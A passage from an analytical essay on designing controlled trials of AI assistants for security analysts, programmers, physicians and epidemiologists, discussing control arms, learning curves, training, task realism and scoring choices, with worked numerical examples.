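Most of this improvement comes from precision, the share of emails analysts called malicious that really were, which rose from 0.42 to 1.00. The perfect score follows from the choice of emails. The agent had wrongly flagged none of the 93, so under the short-queue calculation analysts saw only malicious emails and could not raise a false alarm. An analyst who marked every email malicious without reading it would have had an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.93 for the real analysts.

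A second calculation assumes that the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Under this assumption, analysts with the agent have a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 score of 0.77. The agent alone would score 0.80 on all three, so human review reduces false alarms but also discards some attacks that the agent had caught. The control arm's recall was 0.79, and the difference between the arms was not statistically significant after adjustment for experience. The agent alone is also a relevant comparison for a team considering full automation. The paper doesn't highlight this comparison, but it can be made from the trial's data.

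The invented mistakes had a much clearer effect. When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email "not malicious", analysts who saw that verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control arm (p = 0.001). They also recognised 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, compared with 65% in the control arm. Both results are consistent with analysts tending to agree with the agent when it says an email is safe. On emails that the agent wrongly flagged, error rates were similar in the two arms (54% and 48%), but each analyst saw only one such email.

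Bono takes these results as a reason to let the agent close the emails it clears, since analysts add little by checking them. Reading 20 cleared emails took the Aware arm about 36 minutes. If one of the 20 was an attack, analysts caught it about half the time, so each catch took more than an hour, compared with about three minutes for flagged emails. But if nobody reads the cleared emails, all of the agent's mistakes go unnoticed by analysts instead of 46% of them. Saving that time is worthwhile only if the agent clears few real attacks or if other defences are likely to stop them. An ordinary filter that closes reports carries the same risk. Nobody in this trial saw a filter's verdicts, so the trial can't show whether analysts would trust a simple "low risk" label as much as an agent's written explanation.

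### Teams that already read every report

A defender of the trial could reply that many teams do review reports in random order. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, says that more than 90% of reports in most organisations are false alarms, but analysts "must still manually review each one". A team that handles reports as they arrive gets attacks and harmless emails in no useful order, much like the control arm. For that team, it is reasonable to estimate that the agent would multiply catches per minute by 6.5, if it is as accurate as it was on the 93 emails. The factor could be even higher where fewer than 10% of reports are malicious.

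This reply is correct for a current-practice control, but it applies to fewer teams over time. Microsoft announced in *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) that from 5 February 2026 its security software would by default automatically investigate emails that users report as phishing, and return a report to the analysts' queue only if it needs their attention. Teams that prefer to read every report can turn the rule off. According to Microsoft's current documentation, this investigation commonly resolves reports in which it finds no threat.

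Customers who want the Phishing Triage Agent, now called the Security Alert Triage Agent, have to disable the automatic rule for reported phishing, because the agent doesn't examine reports that the rule has already resolved. A team with default settings that buys the agent is therefore replacing one automatic system with another. The trial's control arm represented Microsoft customers who read every report in 2025. It still represents customers who have opted out of the rule, but not those who have left it on.

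Besides adopting the agent or doing nothing, even a team that does read everything could install an ordinary filter, or switch one back on, and keep its analysts' current way of working. The 6.5 measures the agent only against doing nothing, and a manager with a limited budget also needs to know whether the agent beats the cheaper filter.

### Adding an arm with simple automation

A three-arm trial can answer both questions if one group works with an unsorted queue, a second with a queue sorted by an ordinary filter, and a third with the agent. Analysts in the filter group, unlike those in the Blind arm, should see which emails the filter has flagged and how often its flags are right, as they would at work.

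Candidates for the filter already exist. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) reviews methods for ranking security queues that use fixed rules, risk scores or machine learning, several of which are available in commercial products. Its own method adds up points for each component of an incident, so that analysts can see why an incident ranks high. Machine-learning filters count as simple automation under the earlier definition of ordinary tools, because analysts can't question them in everyday language.

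To keep the comparison fair, the filter's developers should tune it on separate emails from the same organisation and fix its settings before the trial. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared fixed rules with a language-model agent on six made-up alerts, without human analysts. The agent found every threat and the rules found 75%, but the rules missed only one threat, so the test was too small to show which works better. Simulated time per alert fell from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes.

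Researchers also have to count the attacks that each system closes without an analyst reading them. The next table applies the trial's average times and catch rates to 1,000 reported emails, 118 of them malicious. The random forest's error rates come from network alerts rather than emails, and the agent's precision and recall are both assumed to be 80%.

| | Emails analysts read | Attacks closed unread | Attacks analysts catch | Analysts' time |
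|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted queue | 1,000 | 0 | 97 | 39 hours |
| Simple filter | 267 | 2 | 95 | 10 hours |
| Agent | 118 | 24 | 83 | 5 hours |

In this invented case, the filter saves 29 hours, but analysts catch two fewer attacks. Moving from the filter to the agent saves another 5 hours, but analysts miss 12 more attacks. They still catch more attacks per minute with the agent than with the filter, but many security teams would gladly work 5 more hours to stop 12 more attacks. If the agent were perfect, as it was on the trial's 93 emails, analysts would catch 104 attacks in about five and a half hours, and the agent would beat the filter on both measures. No published trial has compared the two systems on the same real emails, so it is unknown which case is closer to the truth.

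Researchers can make the comparison fairer by setting both systems to pass the same number of emails to analysts, then counting the attacks each one catches. They can also set both to miss the same share of attacks, then compare the analysts' time. Otherwise, a filter set to pass on more emails than the agent will look slower, even if it could be just as fast at the same miss rate.

The extra arm is unnecessary if every likely buyer already has a filter. The researchers can then drop the unsorted queue and give the control arm the filter. The same reasoning applies outside email. A trial of an AI assistant that warns epidemiologists about possible outbreaks could give one group a simple rule that raises an alarm when weekly cases exceed the seasonal norm by a set amount. If the assistant does no better than the rule, a health agency can get the same benefit from a few lines of code.

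## Training time with the assistant and with the ordinary tools

Because people need practice with any tool, a trial can give a misleading estimate of an assistant's usefulness even when the control arm has the right tools. If the participants are analysts who have used the same log-search software for six years but first saw the assistant an hour ago, the trial will probably underestimate the assistant. It will overestimate the assistant if they are recruits who have never used the log-search software, because the control arm will struggle.

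### A learning curve that reverses the result

In this invented example, an analyst's time per case depends on h, the hours of practice with the assistant:

minutes per case = 30 + 20 × exp(−h/10)

The term exp(−h/10) starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 with practice, so the time falls from 50 minutes towards 30. The control analysts have used their ordinary tools for years and take a steady 40 minutes.

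| Hours of practice | Minutes per case with the assistant | Compared with the control arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 25% slower |
| 1 | 48.1 | 20% slower |
| 7 | 39.9 | About the same |
| 10 | 37.4 | 7% faster |
| 30 | 31.0 | About 22% faster |

A trial that tests analysts after a one-hour introduction would find that the assistant slows them down by 20%. Testing the same people with the same software after 30 hours of practice would show a gain of about 22%. An average can also hide this change. Over an eight-hour day following the introduction, analysts would average about 42 minutes per case, 6% slower than the control arm, even though they would be slightly faster than the control arm by the evening.

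On this curve, an analyst needs about 7 hours to match the control arm's speed and about 15 hours to make up for the cases lost while learning. That is little time for someone who investigates alerts full-time. But an epidemiologist who uses a similar assistant for five hours a year would still take 42 minutes per task at the end of the first year, even if they forgot nothing.

The opposite bias arises when the control arm hasn't learned to use the ordinary tools. Suppose the trial recruits people who don't know the log-search software and need 60 minutes per case with it. The assistant writes the searches, so the treatment arm needs only 48 minutes. The trial would report a 20% time saving, but 48 minutes is 20% longer than the 40 minutes that experienced staff take. Microsoft's first trial of Copilot with security professionals may have had this problem, since its participants worked without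 their standard tools.

### Training, skill and use

"Experience" can mean several things, and each can bias the estimate of what practised staff would gain.

| What participants may lack | Example | Likely effect on the measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training in this assistant | Not knowing that it can search email records | Too small |
| General skill with AI | Accepting a confident wrong answer | Too small |
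| Familiarity with the ordinary tools | Not knowing how to filter logs by user | Too large |
| The habit of using the assistant | Forgetting to open it | Too small |

Paskov and colleagues use "AI literacy" to mean proficiency in using AI, including writing prompts, interpreting the output and combining AI with other tools. One researcher they interviewed expected AI to give a complete novice little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. General skill doesn't replace training in a particular product, because an analyst who writes excellent prompts may still not know which databases a security assistant can reach.

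Training can raise the measured gain by changing both how often and how well people use the assistant. Suppose untrained analysts open the assistant on 40% of cases and save 5 minutes each time, an average of 2 minutes per case. After a course, they open it on 80% of cases and save 10 minutes each time, an average of 8 minutes per case. The benefit of access has quadrupled because the frequency of use and the time saved per use have each doubled. Usage logs would let researchers separate these two effects, so a manager would know whether staff need reminders to use the assistant or lessons in how to use it.

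### METR's programmers and their practice with Cursor

Most of the useful evidence about practice comes from programmers and physicians. They are only stand-ins for defenders, but they too are skilled people with established tools.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports the METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI. They worked on large software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. All of them had used AI before, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor.

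METR gave participants a short live course in Cursor and checked that they could get it to edit their files, accept the changes and undo them. This tested basic competence, well short of the mastery participants had of their own projects after years of practice. The design therefore seems prone to the first bias.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) made this criticism on his blog, arguing that AI tools have "a much steeper learning curve than most people expect". He cited as evidence the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who did work faster with AI.

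METR's analyses give three reasons to doubt that a lack of practice explains the slowdown. Programmers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out up to the first eight tasks each person did with AI made little difference. And the programmers did not clearly improve over their first 50 hours of use. If they had followed the invented curve above, they would have gone from a large loss to a large gain within that time.

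The evidence from the most experienced user also weakened after METR published the paper. A second participant, who was slower with AI, reported having had more than 100 hours of Cursor experience before the trial, rather than the smaller amount originally given. Including this participant's tasks reduces the estimated speedup for people with over 50 hours of experience from about 25% to about 0%.

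The trial provides some evidence against a learning curve lasting a few days, but almost none about a longer one. Two people are too few to show the effect of hundreds of hours of practice, and METR warns that there is too little data for firm conclusions even from comparisons within the first 50 hours.

Familiarity with the work may matter more than practice with Cursor. AI slowed the programmers more on the kinds of task they knew best. One programmer had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves a version of the code, and estimated that AI saved three hours on a task involving them. A trial that gives SOC analysts alerts from their own network could find a smaller gain from AI than one that uses an unfamiliar network, even if all the analysts have had the same training.

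Asking the participants would not have revealed any of this. Before the trial they expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Researchers therefore can't rely on analysts to say when they have practised enough.

Returning programmers in METR's second trial appeared to work faster with AI. By then they had months of extra practice, but the AI models had also improved, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

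### Physicians with and without AI training

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested untrained users in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases using conventional resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, either alone or with GPT-4. Participants had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing which arm a physician was in.

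The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 points in favor of GPT-4 (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts. The physicians had received no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 had never used the chatbot or had used it less than once a month.

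The researchers had chat records for 22 of the 25 physicians in the treatment arm, and all 22 had used the model, so lack of access or refusal to use it does not explain the result. But a physician who asked one vague question counted as a user, as did one who worked through every case with the model.

Physicians who used the chatbot more than monthly scored 5 points higher with access to it, while the others scored half a point lower. Skill with the chatbot could explain this pattern, but both estimates are compatible with no effect, and frequent users may differ from other physicians in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test poor prompting or any other explanation for its result.

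A later trial in Pakistan trained its participants first. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for 58 physicians who worked on up to six cases in 75 minutes between December 2024 and May 2025. The treatment arm used GPT-4o, a newer model, alongside conventional resources and scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for the control arm. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

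The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar et al., 2025), required at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output. LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led the trial, reports that participants completed 20 hours.

Both arms of the Pakistan trial had the 20 hours of training, so the trial measures how much access to the assistant adds for trained physicians, not how much training adds. The model, the physicians and the time limit also differed between the two trials, so the results don't show that training raised the gain from 2 points to 27.5.

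The trials differ most in their control arms. If the scores are comparable, Pakistani physicians with AI did slightly worse than American physicians without it, and the bigger gain came from a much lower starting point. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a trial with 68 students, also suggests that a weak control arm leaves room for a large gain. The rate of correct diagnoses was 32.4% with traditional resources and 77.5% when students also had GPT-4o.

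We can roughly allow for the starting point by comparing the share of the gap between the control arm and the AI alone that physicians closed. In the American trial, physicians with access closed 2 points of a 16-point gap, or about an eighth. In Pakistan, the AI alone scored 11.5 points above the treatment arm, so the gap was about 39 points, and the trained physicians closed 70% of it. This suggests that the low starting point isn't the whole explanation and that training may have helped, though a newer, easier-to-use model could have had the same effect.

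The type of task matters too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes another trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. According to the review, the contrast with the diagnostic trial may come from differences in the tasks, the information available or the scoring.

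Developers can also reduce the skill that users need. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) followed up on the American result with a trial that gave GPT-4 built-in instructions for working with a physician on a diagnosis. A security assistant with ready-made prompts for common alerts might likewise take less time to learn than a general chatbot, so an hour of training could be enough for one product and far too little for another.

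### A voluntary hour of training in Basel

The Swiss trial of data analysis with ChatGPT shows why researchers should not make training optional. Dhokotera and colleagues invited all participants to a one-hour session on ChatGPT's built-in analysis a month before the test, and gave them a subscription to practise with. Of those who reported whether they had attended, 73% of the R or Stata group and 57% of the built-in group had done so.

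People who attended the training session scored about 4 points lower out of 17 than people who did not. The researchers doubt that the session did harm. They suspect confounding, since people who felt unsure of their skills, for example, may have been more likely to attend. The session may also have encouraged some students to trust ChatGPT without checking its work, but the trial has no data on this.

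The month of access has a similar weakness, because some people may have used the subscription daily and others not at all. The session also covered the tool that only one arm would use on its own, while participants in the other arm had to combine ChatGPT with R or Stata, which is a different skill. In that arm, people who rated themselves beginners with ChatGPT averaged 5.2 points and the rest averaged 10.2. In the built-in arm, beginners did as well as everyone else. The groups are tiny, but the result fits the idea that combining two tools takes more practice than using one.

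### First-day use or practised use

The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed proposed handling differences in participants' skill with AI by screening recruits for proficiency, stratifying the random assignment by experience, giving introductory training, or adjusting for skill in the analysis.

Screening for skilled users produces a result that applies only to them, which is useful if the organisation's staff are also skilled. Stratifying, which means randomising beginners and experienced users separately, gives each arm a similar mix but doesn't help if everyone in the sample is a beginner. Introductory training moves everyone along the learning curve, though perhaps only from the first row of the table above to the second. Adjusting for skill afterwards can't show how beginners would perform with practice, because the experienced users may have been better analysts to begin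 with.

Which stage of the learning curve to measure depends on the decision. First-day performance matters when people will use an assistant briefly or at short notice, for example when a health agency brings in staff from other departments during an outbreak. Practised performance matters more to a SOC considering a three-year contract. It also matters to governments that want to know what a model will make possible once people have learned to use it. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they will use it in a few years.

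Long practice with the assistant also increases the risk, noted in METR's paper, that people become worse at working without AI. If an analyst's unaided time rises from 40 to 45 minutes while the assisted time stays at 31, the measured saving grows from 9 minutes to 14, although the assistant has not improved. A separate control group that has kept working with ordinary tools would avoid this error.

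### Designs that measure both

The simplest improvement is to give both arms the same number of training hours. In an add-on trial, the treatment arm might spend ten hours learning the assistant while the control arm spends them learning advanced log searches. The comparison then accounts for what analysts could have learned in the time spent on the assistant. But equal hours don't produce equal skill. Ten more hours will hardly change an analyst with six years of practice, and may leave a newcomer far from competent. If the aim is to compare practised users, researchers should set a standard for each tool, such as completing three practice cases without help, and let people train until they reach it.

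Researchers could measure the learning curve directly by testing both arms after 1, 10 and 30 hours and reporting the gain each time. In the invented example, they would find a loss of 20%, then gains of 7% and about 22%. The control arm has to repeat the sessions as well, because everyone gets better at the test itself. Cases should appear in a different order for different people, so that easy cases in the last session aren't mistaken for learning.

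Long trials of this kind are feasible. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices had 39 four-hour sessions, or up to 156 hours per person. But an AI company may update its model during such a trial. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model began to refuse more requests after an update. Results could then change between the first week and the eighth because of the software instead of practice, so researchers need to keep the same version of the model or at least record when it changes.

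A third design crosses training with access, randomly assigning analysts to four groups. These average times per case are invented:

| | Ordinary tools only | Ordinary tools and the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Training | 38 minutes | 34 minutes |

Access to the assistant adds 8 minutes per case for untrained analysts but saves trained analysts 4. The training course also saves 2 minutes per case for analysts without the assistant, perhaps because it teaches them to plan an investigation. A trial that compared only trained analysts who have the assistant with untrained analysts who don't would show a saving of 6 minutes and attribute all of it to the assistant, even though 2 of those minutes came from the course.

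The American physician trial included only the groups in the top row of this table, and the Pakistani trial only those in the bottom row, so the two together can't show what training contributes. A trial with all four groups could, but it needs more participants. One of its groups would also consist of analysts who know how to use the assistant but have to work without it. They have the skill and the motive to open a chatbot anyway, so the researchers should monitor that group most closely for contamination.

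## Task realism and the expertise of participants

An analyst who sees an odd login at work can ask the colleague who set up the account, search last year's tickets for the same alert, run a query saved months ago, or escalate the case to someone more senior. A trial set in an imaginary company usually offers none of these options. Participants in the control arm may therefore perform well below their normal level, even with all their ordinary tools and plenty of practice using them. Recruiting novices can also lower the control arm's performance, because they lack the knowledge of experienced staff.

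### What an artificial task takes away

An artificial task can make an assistant look better or worse, depending on which arm relied more on whatever is missing. These average times per case are invented:

| Setting | Ordinary tools | Ordinary tools and assistant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' own workplace | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | 20% |
| Imaginary company with searchable logs | 45 minutes | 27 minutes | 40% |
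| Imaginary company with the evidence in a folder | 25 minutes | 23 minutes | 8% |

In the second row, analysts work without their colleagues, their saved queries or their sense of what is normal in the organisation. The assistant made little use of these, so removing them widens the gap between the arms. In the third row, the researchers have already gathered the evidence, so the control arm no longer has to search for it and an assistant built to search live logs can add little.

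Bono's phishing trial could have erred in both directions. Analysts received ready-made folders, so they didn't have to collect evidence, but they also couldn't ask the employee who had reported the email. They had to call each email malicious or not malicious, and couldn't escalate it or change their answer later.

Testing participants in a quiet setting, on one case at a time, also removes interruptions. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes analysts in security operations centers (SOCs) as managing several tasks at once and depending heavily on communication. An assistant that investigates one alert while the analyst handles another could save more time in a busy SOC than in a test with one case at a time.

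### Reverse engineering with and without an LLM

Defenders who find a suspicious program usually have only the compiled file, without the source code its author wrote. Working out what the program does is called reverse engineering. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues tested how much LLMs help with this work.

The researchers first surveyed 153 practitioners about how they used LLMs, then designed two challenges with help from 13 experts. One challenge used a server with its own communication protocol, and the other used an encrypted file manager. Each program had 26 functions and just over 400 lines of code. Participants had to explain in writing how an intruder could read a protected file.

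The analysis covers 48 people, half of them self-described experts and half novices, and over 109 hours of recorded work. Each person solved two challenges and had LLM help on one of them, chosen at random. Experts reported an average of six years' experience and novices two. The researchers recruited most participants through personal and professional contacts and sought people who had already used LLMs for reverse engineering.

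In both conditions, participants had a text editor, a web browser and IDA Pro 9, a professional program with a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something like source code. They could not run the challenge program or use a debugger, which lets an analyst pause a running program and inspect its memory. The LLM condition added a chat window and six functions inside IDA Pro, such as summarising code or renaming its variables. Participants could choose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

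Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8, and the main measure was points per minute. Novices averaged 0.04 without an LLM and 0.07 with one, a 98% gain when calculated from the unrounded averages (p = 0.03). Experts' marginal gain was not statistically significant. Novices with an LLM did not differ significantly from experts, although groups of 24 are too small to show that they were equal.

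Elsewhere, the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would reduce their gain to about 17%. The 0.04 is more likely to be right because the 0.06 probably mixes the two conditions, since the scores printed with it (3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts) match the averages over all the explanations.

The scoring may have favoured the LLM. Five of the 14 checkpoints across the two challenges gave a point for naming a standard algorithm, such as Base64 or AES, and LLMs are good at recognising these. Scoring by points per minute also favours people who stop early. Someone who earns two points in 15 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns six in an hour, but understands much less of the program.

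Experts with an LLM spent less time on four functions that implemented standard algorithms and more on two that were specific to the challenge. An average over the whole task would not show this shift. LLM users also ended up with more names, comments and other labels in the code, but better understanding correlated only with the labels that people created themselves, not with those that the LLM added directly.

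LLMs caused some clear harm. After the LLM suggested a memory flaw that did not exist, three participants reported it, and each spent more than three times the average time on the function concerned. People who used the vulnerability-finding feature more tended to understand less, although struggling participants may have turned to it more often.

A summary by EURECOM, a French research institute whose staff took part, overstates this harm. According to the summary, participants pursued false hypotheses introduced by the LLM in about 20% of sessions. The paper reports that 20 of the 96 explanations contained a misunderstanding, but half of those came from people working without an LLM.

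The ban on debuggers probably hurt experts more than novices, since experts know how to use them. If so, experts in the control condition had fewer tools than in their normal work, which would usually inflate the gain from AI, yet their gain was negligible. But the LLM was restricted too, because its built-in functions worked on one piece of code at a time. An AI agent that can read and run a whole program might help experts much more.

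### Why novices act like a weaker control

Recruiting novices increases the measured benefit of AI much as taking tools away from experts does, because an LLM can supply knowledge that experts already have. With the same software and LLM, a trial of novices alone would have shown that AI roughly doubled the rate of understanding, while a trial of experts alone would have shown almost no effect.

When a trial mixes experts and novices, the average gain may not describe either group. Suppose the two groups are equal in number, and experts stay at 0.08 points per minute while novices rise from 0.04 to 0.07. The combined rate then rises from 0.06 to 0.075, a gain of 25%. A different share of novices would change that figure even if the AI stayed the same. In Microsoft's Copilot trials, novices gained far more accuracy than professionals.

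Years of experience are only a rough guide to expertise. In the phishing trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught a larger share of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, by 8 to 9 percentage points. Bono suggests that junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. A trial of phishing triage should therefore recruit people who do that job, even if they are junior.

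Novices are the right participants when an organisation will give the assistant to novices. But a new employee has colleagues to ask and senior staff to check the work, whereas a novice in a trial usually works alone. Cost also pushes researchers towards less experienced participants. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

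### What analysts ask AI to do at work

Field studies can show what a realistic task should contain. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries in *LLMs in the SOC*, which 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. According to Ndichu and colleagues, about 31% of the queries concerned understanding or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing and editing text. For example, an analyst might paste in an unfamiliar command from a log, ask what it does and return to the investigation.

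In an analysis led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, only 4% of analysts' requests to AI sought a direct answer such as "is this malicious?" (CSIRO, 2025). Analysts more often asked for evidence and context to inform their own decisions. A trial that scores only final verdicts would therefore miss much of what these analysts used AI for.

The 4% partly reflects the tool's limits. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the evidence it needed for a verdict. The analysts were also volunteers, and a few of them sent a large share of the queries.

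An assistant with access to an organisation's own data can do more of the job. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that two of the researchers built during 14 months as analysts in a university security operations centre. The agent searched logs, checked suspicious addresses against threat intelligence, traced devices to their owners and drafted a report with a verdict. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets from late April to July 2026.

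Analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as benign. Fifteen of the 26 were the same kind of alert, about software that opens a route into the network from outside. The analysts had what Banstola and colleagues call "a base rate that lives in the analyst's head", because they knew that students on this campus often ran such software.

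If researchers set those 15 alerts in an imaginary company, the control arm would lose this advantage. Analysts might spend half an hour on an alert that they would normally close in a minute, while the agent would do about as well as before. A written briefing on what is normal in the company would restore some of the lost knowledge, but the researchers would have to give it to both arms and to the assistant.

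People use an assistant differently when they are responsible for the result. One agent at first reported its search results only as text, and analysts used it on three tickets in more than four weeks. Use rose sharply after the researchers added screenshots of the original sources, which analysts could check quickly and attach to reports filed under their own names. Trial participants who face no consequences for a mistake may skip this checking, so a trial can overstate the time an assistant saves.

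The three analysts who used the agent most estimated that it saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but the study had no control arm. The researchers considered controlled experiments "not feasible" in the security operations center (SOC). Analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and estimated from memory how long manual work took. One analyst had estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, then took a median of 20.6 minutes with the agent. Depending on which tickets the analyst chose, the agent may have saved no time, although the recorded time also included interruptions.

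### Choosing tasks, threat rates, time limits and scores

A trial of a single task can greatly exaggerate the gain for the whole job. If writing a summary takes 10 minutes of an hour-long investigation, an assistant that halves the writing time shortens the investigation by only 8%. In Microsoft's Copilot trial with professionals, the number of key facts in the summaries rose by 49%, far more than accuracy on the questions about the attack did.

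The share of real threats in the test also matters. Only 11.8% of the emails in the phishing trial's original sample were malicious, but each analyst's queue contained 20%. At the original rate, a queue of 25 emails would contain about three attacks instead of five, giving researchers less data on missed attacks. The higher rate also makes an analyst's warnings look more reliable. For example, if an analyst catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless emails, 40% of the flagged emails would be malicious at the trial's rate, compared with about 26% at the original rate.

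| Malicious share of 1,000 emails | Attacks flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| 12% | 96 | 264 | 27% |
| 1% | 8 | 297 | 3% |

Researchers can recalculate results for a lower threat rate, as Bono did for productivity, but they must assume that people would behave the same way at that rate. An analyst who has seen 99 harmless emails in a row may examine the hundredth less carefully than one who has just found an attack, and researchers can detect this only by testing at a realistic rate.

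Time limits can make AI assistance appear to save less time than it does and to raise success rates more than it does. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of people repairing security flaws in software with and without an LLM, allowed 30 minutes per repair and recorded unfinished work as taking 30 minutes and failing every test. If a repair really takes 45 minutes without AI and 25 with it, this rule shrinks the measured saving from 20 minutes to 5. It also produces success rates of 0% without AI and 100% with it, although everyone without AI would have finished 15 minutes after the limit. A time limit is realistic only if people doing the job face a similar deadline.

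A scoring rubric can also reward the wrong result. *Helpful or Harmful?* checks repairs with tests that participants can see and with hidden security tests. A repair that keeps the program working but leaves the flaw open counts as a "fake fix". Without the security tests, an assistant that quickly produced convincing fake fixes would appear very successful.

### EpiPlanAgent and outbreak planning

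The evaluation in *EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has several of these problems. It tested an AI system that turns a short outbreak report into a list of actions, each with a deadline and a responsible organisation. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the city's Center for Disease Control and Prevention recruited 25 public health professionals with an average of 8.5 years' planning experience, and wrote 16 scenarios covering eight diseases, including cholera, dengue fever and influenza.

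Three experts scored each plan by the share of required actions it contained. Plans made manually scored 68.7% on average and took 24.5 minutes, compared with 82.4% and 1.5 minutes for plans made with EpiPlanAgent.

The design of the EpiPlanAgent study is unclear. The paper describes both a before-and-after comparison and random assignment to a manual group or an EpiPlanAgent group. Its breakdown by seniority lists all 25 participants as EpiPlanAgent users, which suggests that everyone used the system. If they planned manually first, they may have done better the second time partly because they had practised or had already seen the scenarios.

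The scoring strongly favoured EpiPlanAgent. The experts' checklist came from national guidelines, and the system's database held official national and local guidance, already split into actions for each of the eight diseases. Once the system had identified the disease, it retrieved every listed action. People in the manual condition relied on memory, internal guidelines and their own document searches. The score therefore mostly measures how completely each method reproduced official guidance, and a searchable copy of the same database might have provided much of the gain without an LLM.

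EpiPlanAgent also revised its plans after a round of simulated expert feedback, which the manual plans did not receive. Its plans scored 78.0% before the feedback and 82.4% after it, so without the feedback its gain over the manual plans falls from 13.7 percentage points to 9.3. The time saving is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 93.9% in most places but 61.8% in its conclusion. The reported times of 24.5 minutes for manual planning and 1.5 minutes for EpiPlanAgent match the larger figure. If the 1.5 minutes cover only the second round, the two rounds together took 3.3 minutes and the saving was about 87%.

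In Mao and colleagues' study of EpiPlanAgent, a planner would have had little time to check the plan. The score counts the required actions a plan includes, so it would not penalise unnecessary or impractical ones. In a real outbreak, planners also have to find out which hospitals have beds and which teams are free, and revise the plan as cases rise. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet fully handle such changes. Their study is reasonable evidence that EpiPlanAgent can quickly assemble standard actions for a familiar disease, but it gives little indication of how much the system would help an experienced team manage an outbreak.

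### The case for narrow tasks

One researcher who was designing a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the tasks are unrealistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another said that studies have to limit the ways participants can approach a problem "to be able to study anything at all". The second view has a lot in its favour, because realistic work is hard to repeat and often hard to score.

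In the university SOC, the agent and the analyst reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. The researchers judged that the agent was clearly wrong on one and that either verdict was reasonable on the other six. A trial made up of tickets like those six would have no reliable answer key. The researchers also couldn't release their tickets or the agent's code, because releasing either would expose the university's security. Basque and colleagues, by contrast, published their challenges and software, so another team can repeat the study with newer models.

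Narrow tasks can also show why an assistant helps or harms. Basque and colleagues recorded the time spent on each function, so they could see that experts saved time on standard algorithms and lost it elsewhere. The phishing trial planted false verdicts, which a SOC could hardly do with real attacks, and so revealed how analysts respond to an agent's mistakes.

These are good reasons to run narrow trials, but they don't justify treating the results as forecasts for a whole job. A 50% reduction in the time spent explaining commands is a useful finding if the researchers report it as a result for that task alone. To predict the effect on an investigation, they also need to know how much of the analyst's time goes into explaining commands and whether checking the AI's explanations uses up the time saved.

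Researchers can keep some of the experimental control of a narrow task while giving experts the resources they usually rely on. They could take closed tickets with well-established outcomes from the participants' own organisation and assign them to analysts who had not worked on them. Analysts in both arms would have the logs as they stood at the time, their saved queries, earlier tickets and a senior colleague to consult. The assistant would search the same logs. The researchers would have to hide the original tickets' conclusions from both the analysts and the assistant.

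A gradual rollout lets researchers test an AI assistant on live work. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that companies often introduce new technology in stages. A SOC could draw lots to decide which teams receive the assistant first, then compare them with the teams still waiting. Everyone would keep their usual colleagues, data and responsibilities, but teams with the assistant could pass AI-written work to waiting teams through a shared ticket system.

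## Blinding and participants' expectations

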